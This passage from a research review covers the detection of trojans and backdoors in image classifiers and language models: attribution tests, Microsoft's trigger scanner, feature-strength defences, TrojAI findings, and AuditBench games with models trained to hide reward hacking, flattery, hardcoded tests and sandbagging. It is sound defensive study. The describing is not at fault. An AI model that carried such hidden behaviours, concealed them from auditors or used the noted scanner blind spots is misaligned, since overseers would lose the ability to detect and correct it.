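At layer 31, gradient attribution marked its highest-scoring features as drivers of the French output, but neither adding nor removing them controlled the language. The features mostly promoted common French words, and Antoun and colleagues conclude that they reflect an output language that was already determined. Attribution scores alone were not enough to show whether the features caused the French output, so an intervention was needed, as with SentiNet's paste test.

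All of these tests started from a known trigger. To approximate an audit in which the trigger is unknown, Antoun and colleagues trained other autoencoders on text that never contained it. At layer 15, one feature made the model switch to French 91% of the time when added to clean prompts, and another made it switch to German 93% of the time. However, the researchers still used triggered prompts to select the candidate features, which an auditor couldn't do. The features may also just represent French and German. In the same runs, rebuilding the activations alone reduced triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German, so the researchers could not test whether the trojan used these features by removing them.

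It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond fixed phrases planted during the main training run. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues) applies causal analysis to trojans planted by later fine-tuning, a more likely route for an attacker who starts from someone else's model.

### Recovering a trigger without a triggered input

A buyer who has only the model must find the trigger before running any of these comparisons. Direct searches for text triggers have done poorly, including on models with target texts from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using training data the model has memorized.

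Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the resulting scanner. Trojaned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. When the scanner prompts a model with the markers that normally separate conversation turns, the model often reproduces parts of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, cuts it into short candidate strings, and tests each one by adding it to ordinary prompts.

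One test examines the attention weights. In this kind of model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so a table of the weights forms a triangle. When the prompt contains a trigger, the table shows two triangles, because the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt. Another test measures how predictable the output is. A request for a poem normally has many possible continuations, but a trigger that forces one fixed reply leaves almost no uncertainty. The scanner uses these signs to rank the candidates.

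Microsoft also found that part of a trigger, in some models a single token, is often enough to activate the trojan. The scanner can therefore succeed by finding only a fragment, but token removal misses triggers whose remaining tokens still activate the trojan.

The scanner needs the model's weights, but not triggered inputs, gradients or knowledge of the trojan's behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger forces a fixed reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that for trojans that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The paper adds that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

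A test with a topic trigger supports that concern. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose trojan responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the trojan. The study's own scoring method ranked this text second, but the first and third were meaningless strings of numbers or arithmetic. This tested only the idea that the trigger will appear in generated text, not the full scanner, but the scanner can't rank a trigger that the model never generates.

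When the trigger is a meaning rather than a string, auditors can also start from the bad behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, assume that the auditor knows what the trojan does but has no prompts that activate it. They find a change to the model's internal activations that produces the behaviour, then compare that change with sparse-autoencoder features to work out what it means, which might be a condition such as "the year is 2028". This approach attributes the behaviour to internal features. It recovered the triggers of simple trojans but failed in more realistic settings. It also requires knowing the bad behaviour in advance, which auditors looking for a hidden objective usually don't.

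## What trojan tests say about other hidden behaviours

Researchers study planted trojans partly because they would like to find faults that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass. A language model might likewise acquire a goal its developers did not intend. Trojans are convenient substitutes for such faults because the experimenter knows the right answer, and the poor results for heatmaps invite a pessimistic argument:

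1. Trojans are strong, simple associations, so they should be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training.
2. Attribution methods often fail to mark a trojan's trigger even when it is in the input.
3. Attribution by itself is therefore unlikely to find subtler hidden behaviours.

### Are planted triggers easier to find?

Casper and colleagues support the first premise by citing *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which assumes that triggers are strong and tests that assumption. The paper's main argument is that without an assumption of this kind, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature.

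Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's training pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". Each poisoned image showed a cat in a hat and was correctly labelled, so a detector would have no obvious reason to flag it. Khaddaj and colleagues also found a trigger without changing any training data. Adding a tennis ball to an image of something else could make an ordinary network predict "tennis ball", and an attacker could use the ball in the same way as a planted patch.

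Every defence therefore has to assume something about the trigger or the data. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is small, which a hat need not be. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

where $g(k)$ is the network's average output on examples with the feature, after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. One more photograph of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve a network's accuracy on that breed, while one more photograph containing sky changes very little. If some other feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

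The test of this assumption used eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and, for each, 100,000 small networks trained on random subsets of the data. In seven of the eight cases, the estimated strength of the trigger separated triggered training images from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUC was only 0.61 because so many images contained the trigger that a network could learn it completely from half of the data, and another example changed nothing. With smaller subsets, the AUC rose to 0.99.

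Computing those figures required knowing which images were poisoned. A search without this knowledge did less well, with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96, but was still useful. Before the defence, networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly, depending on the attack. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the most suspicious images and retrained, the range was 83% to 85%. This is good evidence that a planted trigger is often the strongest feature in a small dataset. The method doesn't help buyers of a finished model, because they have no training data to divide into subsets.

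If a trigger is just a strong feature, trojans differ from natural faults only in degree, and some natural faults may be as strong as a trojan. Casper and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They ran SNAFUE, their search through real photographs, on an ordinary ImageNet network. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the five classes the network most readily confused with it and looked for small natural images that would change the prediction to each of those five.

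Of the 50,000 natural images selected, 6.9% worked as triggers at least half of the time. Between unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic-related objects, only one in 1,000 worked that often. The planted patches worked 92% to 98% of the time. The comparison is loose because the networks differed, but it suggests that accidental triggers are usually much weaker than planted patches. A search can still find them. Pictures of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and black-and-white birds made it predict "killer whale".

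### Natural trojans in the TrojAI models

To look for natural trojans, the TrojAI test team examined the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as trojaned. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They tended to have had more adversarial training than the other clean models, though not in every round. In Round 5, half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use.

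Such a model might contain an accidental trigger, or the detectors might have performed poorly on unfamiliar data. To investigate, the team searched the Round 11 traffic-sign models for patches that changed their predictions. The patches most similar to planted triggers covered 5% to 15% of the sign.

On trojaned models, the search sometimes recovered the planted trigger. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time and started from a class the trigger affected, 73% produced the trigger's target class. When the team excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, success rates for clean and trojaned models looked similar. Reese and colleagues conclude that accidental patches are less reliable than planted triggers, which almost always work.

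This supports the view that trojans are easier to find, but only for one kind of fault, because the team searched for patches shaped like the planted ones. The team also wanted to know whether accidental triggers cause false alarms, but Round 11 was poorly suited to testing this because only one of its 108 clean models had fooled at least half of the detectors.

Another experiment found a natural fault with no location in the image. The team trained a network to classify satellite images of about 60 kinds of site, such as airports and hospitals, then checked whether its errors depended on when and where each image was taken. For one class, let $p$ be the error rate on $n$ images taken under one condition, $p'$ the rate on $n'$ images taken under another, and $p^*$ the rate for both groups together. The score is

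$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

For example, if the network misclassifies 300 of 1,000 morning images and 200 of 1,000 afternoon ones, the score is about 5.2. A score above 2 or below −2 is usually considered significant. For military facilities, comparing images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with those from the rest of the day gave a score of −14.3. The team tried many time windows and reported the most extreme score, which exaggerates the effect, but a score this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

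A heatmap would be a poor way to discover this fault. The time of day may affect the shadows, the haze and the colour of the ground, and an auditor who saw the shadows highlighted would still have to guess that the time of day mattered. The test team found the effect by comparing error rates, which required labels and a record of when each image was taken.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Reese and colleagues say natural trojans are generally harder to detect than planted ones. The claim is reasonable, but they did not test it, since their experiments on this subject measured attention in models with planted triggers.

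### What the heatmap failures cover

The most widely applicable negative result comes from Casper and colleagues' test of 16 attribution methods, but it covers only their patch triggers, not the fork or jaguar-fur ones. The test measured how well a heatmap outlines a patch, not whether the heatmap would draw an auditor's attention to it.

SentiNet, the evolutionary filter and MISA all used attribution successfully, but they worked on inputs that contained the trigger and then tested whatever the attribution marked. Their success therefore does not contradict a claim about attribution by itself.

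Another weakness in generalising from trojans to subtler behaviours is that stronger associations are not always easier for an attribution method to mark. If a strong trigger's effect has levelled off, as in the earlier saturation example, the plain gradient can miss it and mark a weaker feature instead. Yang and colleagues' more visible watermarks were also sometimes harder to locate.

The networks that recognized dogs by a bamboo background probably had a more ordinary fault than those that responded to a smiley patch. Most of the attribution methods responded to the bamboo, yet some people who saw the heatmaps still recommended the model. A subtler fault would presumably be even harder to recognize, even with an accurate heatmap. The pessimistic conclusion may therefore be right, but for somewhat different reasons. Detection requires an input on which the behaviour appears and a person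 who recognizes that the highlighted feature should not matter.

### Auditing language models for planted behaviours

Language models allow a more direct test, called an auditing game, in which people try to identify a model's hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), whose model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated, and had been trained to conceal it. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. *AuditBench* also uses two techniques from that study, neither of which is a form of attribution: making the model write the user's side of a conversation, and making it continue plain text outside any conversation.

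In another game (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 test models from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. Each model had one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appeared in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, needed a particular context.

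The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder version used answers rewritten to remove the confessions, and the stronger version also penalized the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

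The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under examination in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. It examined every model 16 times with each configuration. The table gives success rates over all the models.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
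|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages that the model wrote itself, in contexts supplied by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
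| Answers from a model steered towards honesty through its activations | 22.3% |

The three best configurations did well because of the helper model. Without it, the investigator often didn't use the tool. For example, in two thirds of the runs where the investigator could ask the model it was investigating to continue plain text, it never did.

Five of the tools used the model's internal activations. Besides honesty steering, they were:

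- steering towards the answers the model gives when someone supplies revealing opening words
- a list of active sparse-autoencoder features
- the logit lens, which converts activations in a middle layer into predicted words
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words

These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

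None of the 13 configurations included input attribution. The sparse-autoencoder tool came closest, but it ranked features by how active they were, not by how much they influenced the answer. AuditBench is therefore only indirect evidence about attribution. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the models and the investigator, so other researchers could add a tool that scores the words of a prompt and compare its result with the 35.5% for chat alone.

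### What helped the investigator

The models trained to favour Anthropic researchers most resemble a trojan, with the user's employer as the trigger. The investigator rarely noticed the behaviour through chat, and none of the activation tools helped. But when the model wrote user messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, apparently because its training conversations had contained such users. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. Against the milder concealment training, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Microsoft's scanner for trojaned language models also uses this tendency to reproduce training examples.

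The activation tools did help in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one of these models, trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with sparse-autoencoder features, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 each with two of the tools that used a helper model.

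Useful evidence did not always lead the investigator to the hidden behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Attribution would probably have the same problem, since someone still has to interpret the list of influential words.

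The tools could also hinder investigations. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have. An attribution tool could similarly give investigators false leads, because a heatmap always has a brightest region.

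Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, but 22.2% for those trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. In the second group, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

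A later audit gives the investigator less information. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor reads a model's answers to a set of questions, then either gives a single description of its hidden behaviour or concludes that it has none. The auditor can find nothing because a tool that flags every model is of little use. The auditor is also told that many planted behaviours appear only in certain tasks and cannot show up in these answers. Attribution scores for the same answers would not help detect those behaviours either.

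### Where attribution could still contribute

The pessimistic argument applies to attribution used alone, and an auditor rarely has to use it alone. Suppose she has already seen a model praise a weak research proposal in response to a 2,000-token prompt. Removing one token at a time would take 2,000 runs, but a single gradient attribution might narrow the search to the word "Anthropic". She could then delete that word, or replace it with another company's name, and see whether the praise disappears. Casper and colleagues acknowledge successes of this kind in searches for adversarial text.

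Attribution to the prompt looks most promising for behaviours that depend on a particular name or phrase, which are also the ones most like trojans. If a model flatters every user, no part of the prompt is responsible, so there is nothing useful for attribution to identify. If it becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, as one group of AuditBench models did, the cause is the length of the conversation, so the scores would probably be spread over many turns. Functional attribution, which compares an answer with trusted examples, might be better suited to behaviours like these, since it detected a trigger with no fixed wording.

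Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A behaviour acquired gradually from varied data might not produce such a small, interpretable change, in which case the success rates above are too optimistic.

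But some of the differences could make accidental faults easier to find than planted ones. The AuditBench models were explicitly trained not to confess, which made them harder to audit. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident might lack such training and might reveal the habit when asked. An accidental fault may also affect many ordinary inputs, as the cow classifier's reliance on grass does, so an auditor's own data would contain examples to explain with an attribution method. A trojan's author, by contrast, can choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary data.
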